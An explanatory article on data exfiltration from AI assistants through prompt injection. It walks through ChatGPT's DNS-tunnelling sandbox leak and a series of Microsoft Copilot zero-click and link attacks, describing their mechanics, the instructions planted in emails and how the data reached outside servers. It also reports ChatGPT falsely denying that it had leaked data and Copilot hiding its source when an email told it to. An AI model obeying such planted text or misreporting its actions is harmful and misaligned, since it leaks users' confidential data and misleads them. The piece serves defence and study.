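# Protecting documents handled by AI systems from data theft as capabilities grow

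## How an AI system that reads documents can be made to leak them

An AI assistant is a product built on a language model that answers requests and may read files, search the web or run code. People and companies now give these assistants contracts, laboratory results, account details and whole folders of internal files. An assistant that can read such documents and reach the internet can send them to an outsider. Since 2023, security researchers have demonstrated many ways to make this happen without a stolen password or a break-in. The outsider writes instructions into something the assistant will read, and the assistant follows them. Security specialists call the outcome exfiltration, the transfer of data to someone who has no right to it. Most published cases are not thefts from real victims but demonstrations by researchers, which vendors then fixed.

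### The path of a document through an assistant

Suppose a purchasing manager receives a PDF offer from a new supplier and asks an assistant to compare it with the company's existing contracts. The manager uploads the offer. The assistant reads the contracts from the company's cloud storage through a connector, a link that lets the assistant read from or act in another service.

OpenAI documents both routes for ChatGPT. For an uploaded PDF, the software extracts the text and places as much as fits in the model's context window, the text from which the model produces its reply. According to OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, that window holds up to 128,000 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 200 pages, and uploaded documents can fill up to 110,000 tokens. Text beyond the limit goes only to a private search index. If several documents together exceed the limit, the software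 divides the first 55,000 tokens evenly among them and the second 55,000 in proportion to how much text remains in each. Spreadsheets usually go to a Python program instead.

OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) describes two main kinds of connector, which OpenAI calls "apps". An ordinary app fetches passages at the time of each request and builds no index. A sync app copies the content in advance, splits it into chunks, stores them in an encrypted index and refreshes them every hour. In both cases, ChatGPT can access only what the manager's own account has permission to open.

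In the next step, retrieval, the model writes a search phrase based on the manager's question, the index returns passages that match it by keyword or meaning, and the software adds them to the context. The model now works from one continuous text containing the vendor's standing instructions, the manager's question, the supplier's offer and extracts from confidential contracts with the supplier's competitors.

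The model may produce a tool call from that text, which is a request in a fixed format that the surrounding software carries out. The request might be to run a search or a piece of code, visit a web page, or send an email. An assistant that takes several such steps without a person approving each one is called an agent. How often a person can intervene depends on the settings. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* lists options from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions", and OpenAI warns that the latter carries elevated risk.

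The answer then appears in the manager's browser, which renders its formatting, links and images. A saved chat remains until the user deletes it or a workspace policy removes it, and OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says that deleting the chat does not delete a separately saved file. OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT* explains that administrators of eligible enterprise workspaces may also have activity records that include the request sent to a connected app and information about the response. A price clause from one contract can therefore be stored in the original file, a sync index, a chat and a log at once.

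### Why the model cannot reliably tell an instruction from a document

Conventional software keeps commands and data apart. Databases, for example, take commands in a language called SQL, and a website that pastes a visitor's input into an SQL command lets the visitor add a command of their own. Programmers prevent this attack, called SQL injection, with parameterised queries, which send the command and the input to the database separately so that the database never interprets the input as a command.

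Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, coined the term prompt injection in 2022 for text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. He named it by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C points out that a language model has no separate channels for instructions and data, because it predicts the next token from all the text so far. He concludes that there may never be a fix that eliminates prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

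Vendors label the parts of the context with hidden markers, called role tags, which show the model where the user's message ends and a tool's output begins. Training teaches the model to rank the user above the tool. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether these tags determine how the model represents text internally. They wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained simple classifiers to recognise each passage's tag from the model's internal activations. Because the wording was the same each time, the classifiers could learn only the tag's effect on the activations. The researchers then ran them on a short conversation about gardening. The classifiers gave passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning under correct tags, 83% with no tags and 85% when the researchers had tagged the entire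 conversation as user text, which shows that style had overridden the tags.

The same measurement predicted leaks. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send data out, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the classifiers measured the least confusion about roles and 70% of the time where they measured the most. These classifiers need access to a model's internals, so the explanation remains an inference for closed commercial models.

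*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (Pant, Lohani and Kumar, 2026) goes further, arguing that perfect prevention inside such a model is impossible. A model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Suppose someone must guess from a vector alone whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, with both equally likely. The lowest achievable error rate is ½(1 − TV), where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of trusted and untrusted vectors. TV is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. The guess can be perfect only if TV is 1, which is impossible at the model's input because the word "terminate" has the same vector in the manager's question and in the supplier's offer.

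The case is weaker deeper in the network, where each vector also reflects the surrounding text and the tags, and Pant and colleagues assume an overlap without proving one. Their theorem also concerns only the narrow requirement that re-encoding the same untrusted content should never change a decision such as whether to run a tool. It exempts systems in which software outside the model makes that decision. This exemption is probably the most useful part of the paper for anyone who has to protect documents, because it suggests that a firm barrier could go in that software.

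Attempts to build a barrier between instructions and data into the model have made some progress. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) tested nine models and found that neither better prompts nor further training separated the two reliably without making the models less useful. *ASIDE* (2025) rotates the vectors that represent data, so the same word enters the network in a different form depending on whether it is an instruction or data. Models with this change separated the two better, even without dedicated safety training. The separation is imperfect, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) still treats a strong boundary as a research goal. According to the survey, delimiters and role labels help but "do not create a hard security boundary".

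### Indirect prompt injection

The manager in the example does not want to attack the company, and the attacker has no access to its assistant. The attacker only has to write something the assistant will read. In this attack, called indirect prompt injection, the hostile instructions are in content that the model processes for the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat and other systems. When a visitor asked for a summary of a web page, text on the page that the visitor could not see still reached the model. The paper also describes delivering instructions by email, through poisoned document collections and inside images, and lists the theft of personal data as one likely use.

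Office files can contain instructions that a person can't see but an AI system can read. *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part III*, Park's 2025 report for the security company Trend Micro, showed that ChatGPT extracted and could act on text formatted as hidden in Word, and that a model could read instructions from an image that looks blank to a person. In the report's fullest demonstration, a Word file disguised as an actor's CV carried code that sent sensitive data to an outside server. The target was Pandora, an agent that Trend Micro had built for the purpose with unrestricted code execution and internet access. The test therefore shows how a capable model behaves when no surrounding safeguards intervene, and is weaker evidence about products on sale.

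Malicious instructions do not have to be hidden to work. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, which deceives people with plausible requests. One attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 looked like a routine email about a staff restructuring, and it worked in half of the tests that used one particular user request. A filter that scans incoming text for attacks does poorly against such messages because detecting one means recognising a lie, often without the relevant context.

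Training makes models refuse many of these instructions, and OpenAI says most attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because of such refusals. Some attacks still succeed. In the contract example, the supplier's offer might contain a paragraph on fair comparison that tells the assistant to gather the prices the company pays the supplier's competitors and send them to an outside address. The manager asked the assistant to gather this kind of information, so only sending it out falls outside the task.

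### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, identified three conditions that together leave an agent open to data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Completely removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft, even if the model follows instructions injected into the content.

The contract comparison has all three, and each serves a purpose. To remove the private data, the manager could give the assistant only the offer. An attacker who wrote the offer could then steal nothing else, but the manager would get a summary instead of a comparison. As a compromise, the manager could supply only the two or three contracts that matter, with names and bank details deleted. This would reduce the loss but not prevent it.

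To remove the untrusted content, an employee would have to read the offer and type its prices, delivery dates and liability terms into a form, which is much of the work the assistant was supposed to save. Other suppliers drafted parts of the existing contracts, so a strict company would have to treat its own archive as partly untrusted too.

The remaining option is to remove the assistant's means of sending data out. Without web access, outside images or links, or the ability to send messages, it can still compare the documents. The injected paragraph could still distort the comparison, for instance by hiding an unfavourable clause, but the competitors' prices would not leak. The manager would no longer be able to have the assistant check market prices online, look up the supplier's record or send a reply. That loss is acceptable for this task, and Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*,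 a running catalogue of cases, also says that the means of sending data out is generally the easiest of the three to remove.

Restrictions can also be partial. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT administrators can limit an email tool to recipients in approved domains, so that the assistant can write only to colleagues. Ordinary software enforces this rule, so it holds even when the model tries to follow an attacker's instruction. Products that claim to detect injections can't guarantee the same protection. Willison argues that a filter that stops 95% of attacks fails by the standards of web security, where attackers can keep trying until one gets through.

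### How data can leave

Closing the exit means closing all of it, and a modern assistant has more exits than its users tend to notice. Engineers speak of egress, the network traffic that leaves a system, and of egress control, which limits where that traffic may go. The main routes are these:

- Web requests. An agent that can open a page can be told to open one whose address contains the stolen text. The attacker's server records the address, and the theft is complete before the page has loaded.
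- Rendered images and links. If the assistant's answer includes an image from an outside server, the browser requests it automatically, again with data in the address. A link does the same once the user clicks. Browsers can enforce a Content Security Policy, a rule that states from which sites a page may load content, but the rule is only as good as its list. Researchers at Noma Security showed in 2025 that the policy of Salesforce's Agentforce still trusted a domain whose registration had lapsed. They registered it themselves and received customer data. Salesforce then corrected the policy and restricted outgoing links.
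- Messages through connectors. An agent may send an email, share a stored file with an outside account or post text where strangers can read it.
- Permitted services. An allow-list is a list of permitted destinations, with everything else blocked. It fails when a permitted destination accepts data from anyone. In the email product Superhuman AI, an injected message caused the assistant to submit the contents of dozens of other emails to an attacker's Google Form, because the product allowed images from the Google domain that hosts such forms. Superhuman fixed the flaw, which Willison recorded in January 2026.
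- Name lookups. Before a computer contacts a website, it asks a name server for the site's numerical address. The name itself can carry data, so information can escape even if a firewall blocks the connection that would follow.
- Copies held by suppliers. The assistant's vendor and the services connected to it may keep what they receive, and someone can steal or demand those copies without manipulating any model.

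### Manipulation, intrusion and accident

Encryption, access controls and monitoring hinder a thief who breaks into the servers that store documents, but they don't stop an assistant that has been manipulated into leaking them. OpenAI, for example, encrypts app data in transit and in storage and lets enterprise customers hold the master keys for much of it. But an assistant comparing contracts for a manager has to read them in plain text, and it reads them with the manager's permissions, so every access check succeeds.

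Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that misuses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone with less. David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies and argues that designers should assume some attacks will work and limit what the system can do when one succeeds. He cites a rule of thumb from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. An assistant reading a stranger's offer would then have no more access to the contract archive than the stranger has. Applied strictly, the rule would forbid the manager's task in its usual form.

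Documents can also leak by accident, without an attacker. OpenAI states that ChatGPT may share relevant parts of a conversation with a connected app and can use information from connected apps to phrase a web search. A confidential price or a supplier's name could end up in a search query because it made the query more precise. Some connected sources restrict such searches. Companies can address accidental disclosure through settings, staff training and decisions about which documents to give the system, but a company that does all this may still be highly vulnerable to prompt injection.

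### Why wider use raises the stakes

Early in 2026, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users and that enterprise customers brought in more than 40% of the company's revenue. That summer it announced more than one billion active users and more than two million businesses, in a blog post that CTV News quoted. Sacra, an analyst site, attributes a figure of 1.2 billion weekly users, dated November 2, 2026, to Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer products. These are the company's own counts, and they do not measure how many users upload confidential material.

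ChatGPT's file library holds up to 500 megabytes for free accounts and 100 gigabytes for the most expensive individual plan, according to OpenAI. With an administrator-managed sync app, a company can also index material from its whole workspace in advance. Each employee still sees only what their permissions allow, but many employees have permission to see far more than they use. A person with access to 4,000 contracts might open ten in a month. An assistant acting for that person can search all of them in response to a one-sentence instruction, even if an outsider wrote it.

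Assistants are also reading more text from strangers, with less supervision. OpenAI says eligible ChatGPT users can set up tasks that start when a new Gmail or Slack message arrives. The task pauses if an action needs approval. Under looser settings, an outsider's email can start an agent working while the account's owner is asleep.

Attackers can also make up for a low success rate by trying many targets. An injection that works once in a thousand attempts is unlikely to work against one purchasing manager, but if it were sent to a million inboxes that agents read automatically, it would succeed about a thousand times.

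## ChatGPT's code environment and the leak through DNS

When a user uploads a file for analysis, ChatGPT often writes a short program and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment on OpenAI's side with restricted access to files and networks. On 30 March 2026, the security company Check Point published a way to make this sandbox send a user's documents to a stranger through domain name lookups, even though OpenAI had cut it off from the internet. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes demonstrations by the company's own researchers, and OpenAI had fixed the flaw by the time the report appeared.

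### The safeguards around the sandbox

OpenAI had blocked the obvious ways for data to leave the sandbox. The sandbox could not open connections to outside servers, and Check Point Research failed when it tried to open one from inside. *Data analysis with ChatGPT*, OpenAI's help page for users who upload spreadsheets and PDFs, still states that the Python environment "cannot make external web requests or API calls". A DNS lookup is neither of these, so the statement would have been accurate even while data could leak through DNS.

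ChatGPT's web search runs outside the sandbox and can reach the internet. OpenAI limits it to stop anyone from putting sensitive chat content into a web address. Willison (2026) tested this limit informally in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files*. An address with a short piece of made-up data got through, but a filter blocked a longer one containing his previous prompt.

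The last barrier was an approval dialog for custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that anyone can build with their own instructions, files and links to outside services. A custom GPT may legitimately send part of a conversation to such a service, for example to look up a flight. Before it does, the dialog shows the user the destination and the data, and the user decides whether to allow the transfer.

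### How a name lookup can carry data

The Domain Name System (DNS) handles name lookups, and no single computer in it holds the whole directory of names and addresses. Rose, Liu and Gibson (2026), in *Secure Domain Name System (DNS) Deployment Guide*, which the US standards institute NIST published for network administrators, describe the path of a lookup:

1. A program asks a small piece of software on its own machine for the address of marketing.example.com.
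2. That software passes the question to a resolver, a server that finds answers on behalf of many machines. If the resolver still has the answer from an earlier lookup, it replies at once.
3. Otherwise the resolver asks one of the internet's root servers, which refers it to the servers for .com, which refer it to the server for example.com.
4. The server for example.com receives the question and returns the address.

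Anyone can register a domain and run the server that answers DNS queries for it. If a program looks up invoice-4471.example.com, the owner of example.com learns the text "invoice-4471", even if no such site exists and the server returns an error. In DNS tunnelling, a program splits data into pieces and looks up a name containing each one, and the attacker's server reassembles the data from the queries it receives. Nobody has looked up these names before, so the resolver has no stored answers and has to forward each query to the attacker's server.

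DNS answers can carry data in the other direction. *RFC 1035* (Mockapetris, 1987), which defines the DNS message format, includes a record type that holds free text.

A ban on outside connections does not stop this, because the sandbox contacts only a resolver, which legitimately communicates with the rest of the internet and forwards the query. Check Point Research says lookups had stayed available as part of the environment's normal operation, but does not say what needed them. One possible reason is that the sandbox installed software packages from an internal OpenAI server, which Willison's post shows it addressed by name. If that was the reason, the sandbox needed to look up only a few internal names, but its resolver would look up any name on the internet.

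The approval dialog did not appear either. OpenAI had designed it for custom GPTs calling outside services, and the system did not classify a DNS lookup as sending data out.

### How much fits into a name

A DNS lookup carries very little data. In Mockapetris's specification, a name takes up at most 255 bytes, including a length byte before each part and a zero byte at the end. That leaves 253 visible characters, counting the dots, and no part between dots may exceed 63 characters. DNS ignores case, so an encoder has 26 letters and ten digits. Using 32 of these 36 characters, it can store five bits in each, since 2⁵ = 32.

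The following calculation is an illustration, not a measurement of the attack that Check Point Research built. Suppose the attacker's domain is as long as example.com. The domain and the necessary dots use up 15 of the 253 characters. Suppose the attacker spends another 14 on a serial number and a session label, so that the server can put the pieces in order. This leaves 224 characters for data:

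224 × 5 bits = 1,120 bits = 140 bytes per lookup

At 140 bytes per lookup, a 2,800-byte summary, about 450 words of English, needs 20 lookups. A five-megabyte scan of the same document would need about 36,000.

Such a narrow channel is poorly suited to stealing a file archive but adequate for stealing conclusions drawn from the files. A more capable model directly helps the thief here, because the better it condenses a long contract, the fewer DNS lookups it takes to get the valuable part out.

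### The "personal doctor" demonstration

An attacker could start the leak with a single prompt that the victim pasted into a chat. People often copy prompts from websites and social media, and Check Point Research suggests that an attacker could present a malicious one as a productivity aid or a trick for unlocking paid features. The promise of paid features would give the victim a reason to overlook strange passages in the prompt. Once the victim had pasted it, every later message in that chat could leak. Depending on the prompt's wording, the sandbox sent out the user's own words, text from uploaded files or the model's conclusions.

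The attack required even less of the victim when the attacker put the malicious instructions into a custom GPT, because the victim then only had to open it. People who build custom GPTs officially have no access to other users' conversations with those GPTs.

For the demonstration, Check Point Research built a custom GPT that acted as a personal doctor. The user uploaded a PDF of laboratory results that included the patient's name, described some symptoms and asked for help interpreting the results. The GPT gave a medical assessment, and nothing about the session looked unusual. Meanwhile, the researchers' server received the patient's identity, taken from the PDF, along with the assessment.

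The PDF itself stayed where it was, but a thief might not have wanted it. An assessment could combine the laboratory values, which mean little to a layperson, with the symptoms the user had typed into the chat. Check Point's blog post *When AI Trust Breaks* claims that AI-generated output is in many cases more sensitive than its source material. The post gives no figures, but the purchasing manager's contracts make the claim plausible. A competitor would learn more from one page listing the lowest price each supplier had accepted than from any single contract. The claim fails where the original itself matters, as with a signed agreement or a passport scan. A summary can also contain mistakes, and a thief without the original cannot check for them.

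### ChatGPT's denial

The user in the demonstration also asked ChatGPT whether it had sent the uploaded data anywhere. Although the server already had the data, ChatGPT answered confidently that it had not sent any and that the file was only in a secure internal location.

When a user asks ChatGPT whether it sent data out, the model generates its answer from its training and the text in front of it, without access to a record of the traffic leaving OpenAI's network. According to Check Point Research, the model operated on the assumption that the sandbox could not send data out, and that assumption alone is enough to produce a sincere-sounding denial. The builder of a malicious custom GPT could also include an instruction on how to answer this question.

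Models also produce reports of transfers that never took place. In a July 2026 thread on OpenAI's forum, *ChatGPT 5.6 uses the offline Python/shell sandbox to do HTTP requests*, a user complained that ChatGPT kept trying to fetch web pages from inside the sandbox. In the user's example, ChatGPT's activity panel listed Apple's documentation as accessed, although the command had failed before retrieving anything. A second user reproduced the error messages.

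Willison recommends opening this panel because ChatGPT can falsely claim in the chat to have run a command, but it can't fake the log of commands and their output. The forum example suggests trusting only the raw output and ignoring the captions around it. But even raw output shows only what a program printed, and a program can look up a domain name without printing anything. An audit therefore needs a record from a component that neither the model nor the attacker controls, which for this leak was the DNS resolver.

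### The remote shell

Since DNS answers could travel back into the sandbox, the researchers could also use the channel as a remote shell, running commands in the sandbox and receiving the results. These commands did not pass through the model, so neither its training to refuse harmful requests nor any checks on its replies applied to them, and nothing appeared in the chat. Check Point Research claims control of the Linux environment that ChatGPT creates for running code, but does not claim to have reached other users' files.

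### OpenAI's fix and Check Point's conclusion

OpenAI told Check Point Research that it had already identified the underlying problem internally, and it finished deploying the fix on 20 February 2026, 38 days before publication. Check Point says there is no indication that anyone exploited the flaw in the wild, but it does not say what evidence it examined, and victims could hardly have noticed such a leak. The resolver's logs would be the place to check for exploitation, if OpenAI kept them.

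According to the forum thread, the sandbox could not resolve the name of Apple's developer site in July, after the fix, which fits a general block on outside lookups. But a failed lookup does not prove that no data left the sandbox, because the attacker only needs to receive the query. A badly built filter could forward the query, discard the answer and show an error inside the sandbox. A better test is to look up a unique name under a domain the tester owns and check whether the query reached that domain's server.

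Check Point Research concludes more broadly that each new tool gives an AI system a larger attack surface, meaning more places for an attacker to try. This leak, for example, could not have happened in a chatbot that couldn't run code. The timing also lends the conclusion some support. Less than four weeks before OpenAI completed the fix, Willison found that the sandbox, which used to run only Python code directly, could now also run shell commands and programs in ten more languages, install packages and receive files from the web. He tried and failed to leak data through the new download tool and thought the features were safe, though he wondered how they would fare against an experienced security researcher. The DNS route was presumably still open at that point.

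The underlying mistake, however, was conventional. Network administrators have dealt with DNS tunnelling for many years, and the fix was to close a network path. The case provides little evidence about whether a more capable model is easier or harder to manipulate.

Check Point also sells security products, and its blog post ends by recommending them as an extra layer beyond the AI vendor's own controls. Software that inspects prompts might have caught a malicious one before an employee submitted it, and software that keeps confidential files out of ChatGPT reduces what there is to steal. Monitoring a company's own network traffic would not have found the leak, because the DNS lookups started on OpenAI's side. *Check Point Research Reveals ChatGPT Data Exfiltration Flaw* (Underhill, 2026), a trade press article, tells organisations to monitor DNS and other outbound channels. Only the operator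 of a sandbox can monitor its DNS lookups, so ChatGPT customers cannot apply this advice to OpenAI's sandbox, though they can follow the article's advice to review custom GPTs.

### Controlling name lookups

OpenAI operates the sandbox that ChatGPT uses, while a company that runs agents on its own machines operates the sandbox itself. The operator's simplest defence is to stop the sandbox from resolving outside domain names. An analysis of laboratory results doesn't need to look up outside names, and internal names can come from a fixed list.

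Some sandboxes need access to certain websites. A proxy, an intermediary server outside the sandbox, can handle the lookups for them. The sandbox sends the proxy a name, and the proxy queries a resolver only if that name is on an allow-list. The check has to come first because the lookup itself can send data out, even if the proxy then refuses the connection.

The alternative is a resolver that answers only for listed names and refuses all others without forwarding them. Rose and colleagues recommend such highly restricted DNS firewalls for industrial equipment and internet-connected devices, which need to reach only a few systems. Much the same is true of a code sandbox. Most of the filtering in their guide instead blocks names already known to be malicious, and an attacker can get past it with a newly registered domain.

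The entries on the list should be full domain names. An entry that allows everything under a hosting company's domain may allow names that the company has handed over to its customers, one of whom could be the attacker. The list controls only DNS lookups, so data can still leave through a permitted website that accepts uploads from anyone.

A program might also bypass its assigned resolver and contact another one. Rose and colleagues advise letting only authorised servers send DNS traffic to the internet. Firewalls can recognise traditional DNS traffic, and most encrypted forms, by port number (the number that tells a computer which service a message is for). DNS over HTTPS is harder to stop because it uses the same port as ordinary web traffic, so administrators have to block the known servers individually. This matters for agents that browse the web, but not for a sandbox that can't open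 outside connections.

Several well-known DNS security features do not prevent tunnelling. DNSSEC uses digital signatures to confirm that an answer comes from the rightful owner of a domain, but in tunnelling the attacker owns the domain. Encrypted DNS protects lookups from eavesdroppers, which, as Rose and colleagues point out, can work to an attacker's advantage. Query name minimisation shows each server only as much of the name as it needs, but the attacker's server needs the whole name.

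DNS logs can reveal tunnelling that filters miss. The guide lists the typical signs: an unusually large number of lookups from one machine, a change in their pattern, known malicious domains, and odd-looking names. Software can detect odd names by measuring entropy, roughly how unpredictable the characters are. Encoded data tends to score higher than a word like "marketing". Two of the guide's three authors work for Infoblox, which sells DNS products, so they have an interest in recommending DNS monitoring, but these signs follow from how tunnelling works.

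The 20 lookups in the example above would not stand out by volume on a busy office network, particularly if the attacker spread them over a day. A log of lookups is far more useful in a sandbox that doesn't need to look up outside names, because even one such lookup is suspicious there.

Where an operator logs lookups also matters, because tools that passively watch network traffic can't read encrypted lookups, whereas the resolver that answers them can. A shared cloud resolver may receive every name but still make it hard to tell which machine sent a lookup, so an operator with thousands of short-lived sandboxes also needs a record of which session used which network address and when. Rose and colleagues warn that logging everything takes considerable resources. They suggest that an organisation might leave known safe domains out of the feed to its alarm system, while keeping a complete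 log for later investigations.

By the time anyone reads that log, the data has already been stolen. Investigators can often recover what the thief took, because the domain names in the log contain the stolen text unless the attacker encrypted it first. The log is then another copy of the confidential material, and the operator has to protect it accordingly.

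## Microsoft 365 Copilot and leaks through links and images

The ChatGPT leak required the victim to paste a stranger's prompt or open a stranger's custom GPT. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, reads its user's inbox, so anyone who knows the user's email address can send it text. Between June 2025 and December 2026, researchers published a series of demonstration attacks in which Copilot sent company data to outsiders, usually through an image or link.

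### How an outsider's email ends up beside confidential files

When an employee asks Copilot a question, it searches the organisation's data through an interface called Microsoft Graph. According to *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the search covers the employee's mailbox, files in OneDrive (personal cloud storage), internal SharePoint sites (shared document libraries) and Teams chats.

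The search returns only what the employee has permission to open, but this check doesn't consider who wrote an item. A stranger's email passes it just as a board paper does, because the email is in the employee's own mailbox. If the purchasing manager asks which delivery terms the company usually accepts, the search might return a signed contract from SharePoint, a Teams discussion of how far the company would go on penalties, and an email about delivery terms from a sender the manager doesn't know. The model then reads all three together.

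The manager does not have to open the email for this to happen. They only have to ask Copilot a question that happens to bring up the email. Researchers call such an attack zero-click because it needs no action by the victim beyond ordinary use.

### EchoLeak

On 11 June 2025, Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, published a zero-click attack of this kind and named it EchoLeak. The vulnerability it exploits is publicly listed as CVE-2025-32711.

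The attacker first had to get the email into Copilot's search results. Retrieval systems commonly convert each chunk of text into a vector and return the chunks whose vectors are closest to the question's. A short email has only one vector, so it is close to few questions. A long email is split into many chunks, whose vectors are close to a wider range of questions. The researchers considered filling a long email with garbled copies of the same message, which a language model can still read but which produce different vectors. In a test with one of OpenAI's embedding models, garbling lowered the cosine similarity between a text and its copy to as little as 0.7, where 1 means that the vectors point the same way. A phrase about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science were more similar than that.

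Aim Labs did not know which embedding model Copilot used, so it wrote a long email with sections on everyday staff matters, such as leave and onboarding, and repeated the instructions in each. Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, though Ravia gives no success rate.

Microsoft screens incoming content with classifiers for cross-prompt injection attacks (XPIA), its term for indirect prompt injection. The email got past them because its instructions appeared to address the human recipient and never mentioned AI or Copilot. Ravia considers such messages inherently difficult, though not impossible, to detect, and adds that there are few good collections of real injections for training a classifier.

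Once the email was in the context, its instructions made the model pick out the most sensitive information there. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the organisation causes the model to use data from inside it. He regards this as the main warning sign in the attack. It is probably a better sign than suspicious wording, because an attacker can reword the email but still has to make the model use information that the email did not contain.

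The attacker then had to get the data out. Copilot writes its answers in Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images, and Microsoft filtered out links to outside sites before the user saw them. The filter recognised the usual form of link, in which the address directly follows the link text, but missed the reference form, in which the link text carries a label and the address appears elsewhere in the answer. An attacker could therefore show the user a link with the stolen text in its address, which would send the text out if the user clicked it.

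An image, unlike a link, needs no click because the browser loads it automatically. The filter also missed images written in the reference form, but the browser blocked the request to the attacker's server because Copilot's Content Security Policy allowed images only from certain sites. The list that Ravia reproduces has 29 distinct entries, nearly all of them for Microsoft's own services.

The researchers therefore looked for a permitted service that would pass the request on. They found a SharePoint function that fetches content from another address, but it worked only if the victim had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. A similar function in Teams required no invitation. The browser requested an image from Teams, as the policy allowed, and Microsoft's server then contacted the attacker's server with the stolen data in the address.

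Copilot normally cites the sources for its answers, which might have alerted the user to the email. But the email included an instruction never to mention it, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot followed the instruction.

EchoLeak could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the earlier conversation and whatever Copilot had retrieved, but not the whole mailbox. If the manager asked about holiday rules, the contracts would probably not be exposed. The attacker had to wait for a question that led Copilot to retrieve something useful, but the attacker's email could stay in the inbox until then.

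Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025 and Microsoft completed its fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that no customers had been affected. To the researchers' knowledge, no administrator setting could have prevented the attack.

### Instructions inside a link

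In January 2026, Varonis, a data security company, published Reprompt, an attack on the consumer version of Copilot that put instructions in a web address. Like many search pages, Copilot accepted a question as part of the address, so a link could open it with the question already filled in. Copilot then acted on the question at once. The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that one click on a genuine Microsoft link started the attack, and the attacker's server then supplied further instructions. Copilot's safeguards against leaks covered only the initial request, so the researchers had it perform each action twice. Microsoft fixed the flaw, which did not affect companies using Microsoft 365 Copilot.

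SearchLeak (CVE-2026-42824), which Varonis published in June 2026, did affect them. In *SearchLeak*, Taler (2026) lists data an attacker could steal, including email messages, meeting details and the one-time codes that many services send as a second login step. A stolen code could help the attacker get into another account.

The attack began with the prefilled question from Reprompt, this time in Copilot's enterprise search. When the victim clicked a link, Copilot searched their email and put what it found into the address of an image. SoylentNews' *SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails* explains that Microsoft had a safeguard for this situation, which wrapped Copilot's output in a marker. The marker makes the browser display the output as plain text, so that no image loads, but the software added it only once the answer was complete. While Copilot was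 still generating, the browser treated the output as part of a web page and requested the image, which sent the data out before the software added the marker.

Bing, Microsoft's search engine, then served as the relay, as Teams had in EchoLeak. The Content Security Policy permitted images from Bing, and Bing passed the request on to the attacker's server. Only the timing error was new. Reprompt had already used the prefilled question, and EchoLeak had used the image and a permitted Microsoft service as a relay. Aim Labs had already included Bing in a list of permitted sites it published in 2025.

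Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical and patched it shortly before Varonis published its findings. The Next Web attributes its CVSS score of only 6.5 to the click that the attack needed. The gap between that score and EchoLeak's 9.3 may overstate how much protection requiring a click gives, because the link led to a Microsoft domain. Thailand's computer emergency response team, ThaiCERT, notes in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) that phishing filters might have difficulty detecting the link. An employee who checked the link's domain would also have found nothing wrong. ThaiCERT reported no active exploitation.

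According to The Next Web, Varonis reported Reprompt to Microsoft in August 2025. Microsoft had about ten months' notice that a prefilled question could carry an attack before it blocked the same method in the enterprise product.

### Messages to the user's own inbox

Copilot Cowork is an agent that carries out longer tasks in Microsoft 365. In May 2026, the security company PromptArmor showed that messages Cowork sent to the user's own inbox could leak files. A mail program may load remote images when the user opens a message, so the message can leak data just as an answer in a browser can. A rule against emailing strangers would not have helped, because the messages went to the user.

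In the Cowork case, the data at risk included pre-authenticated file links, which open a file for anyone who has the link, without a login. The method was the same as in EchoLeak, putting secret data in a web address, but the use of these links was new. EchoLeak and SearchLeak put extracts in the address, while a pre-authenticated link takes up little space and gives the thief the complete file if used before it expires. This removes the size limit that made the DNS channel in ChatGPT poorly suited to stealing original files.

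### ReLeak

The EchoLeak team became Cato AI Labs after Cato Networks bought Aim Security in September 2025. On 3 December 2026, the team's *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) announced three more zero-click chains in Copilot that turned emails into data theft. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the researchers used AI agents to write and test the malicious prompts. Criminals can automate the search for a working prompt in the same way, so a filter that blocks only familiar wording becomes less useful.

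All three chains began like EchoLeak, with an email that Copilot processed during a normal request. Copilot did not simply follow blunt commands, but Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that instructions resembling legitimate requests deceived it. Microsoft's injection classifiers again failed to stop them. The chains differed in how the data left:

- Images through Bing (CVE-2026-124115). Copilot put confidential information into the address of a Markdown image, and Bing forwarded it to the attacker's server. Every step had a precedent in EchoLeak or SearchLeak.
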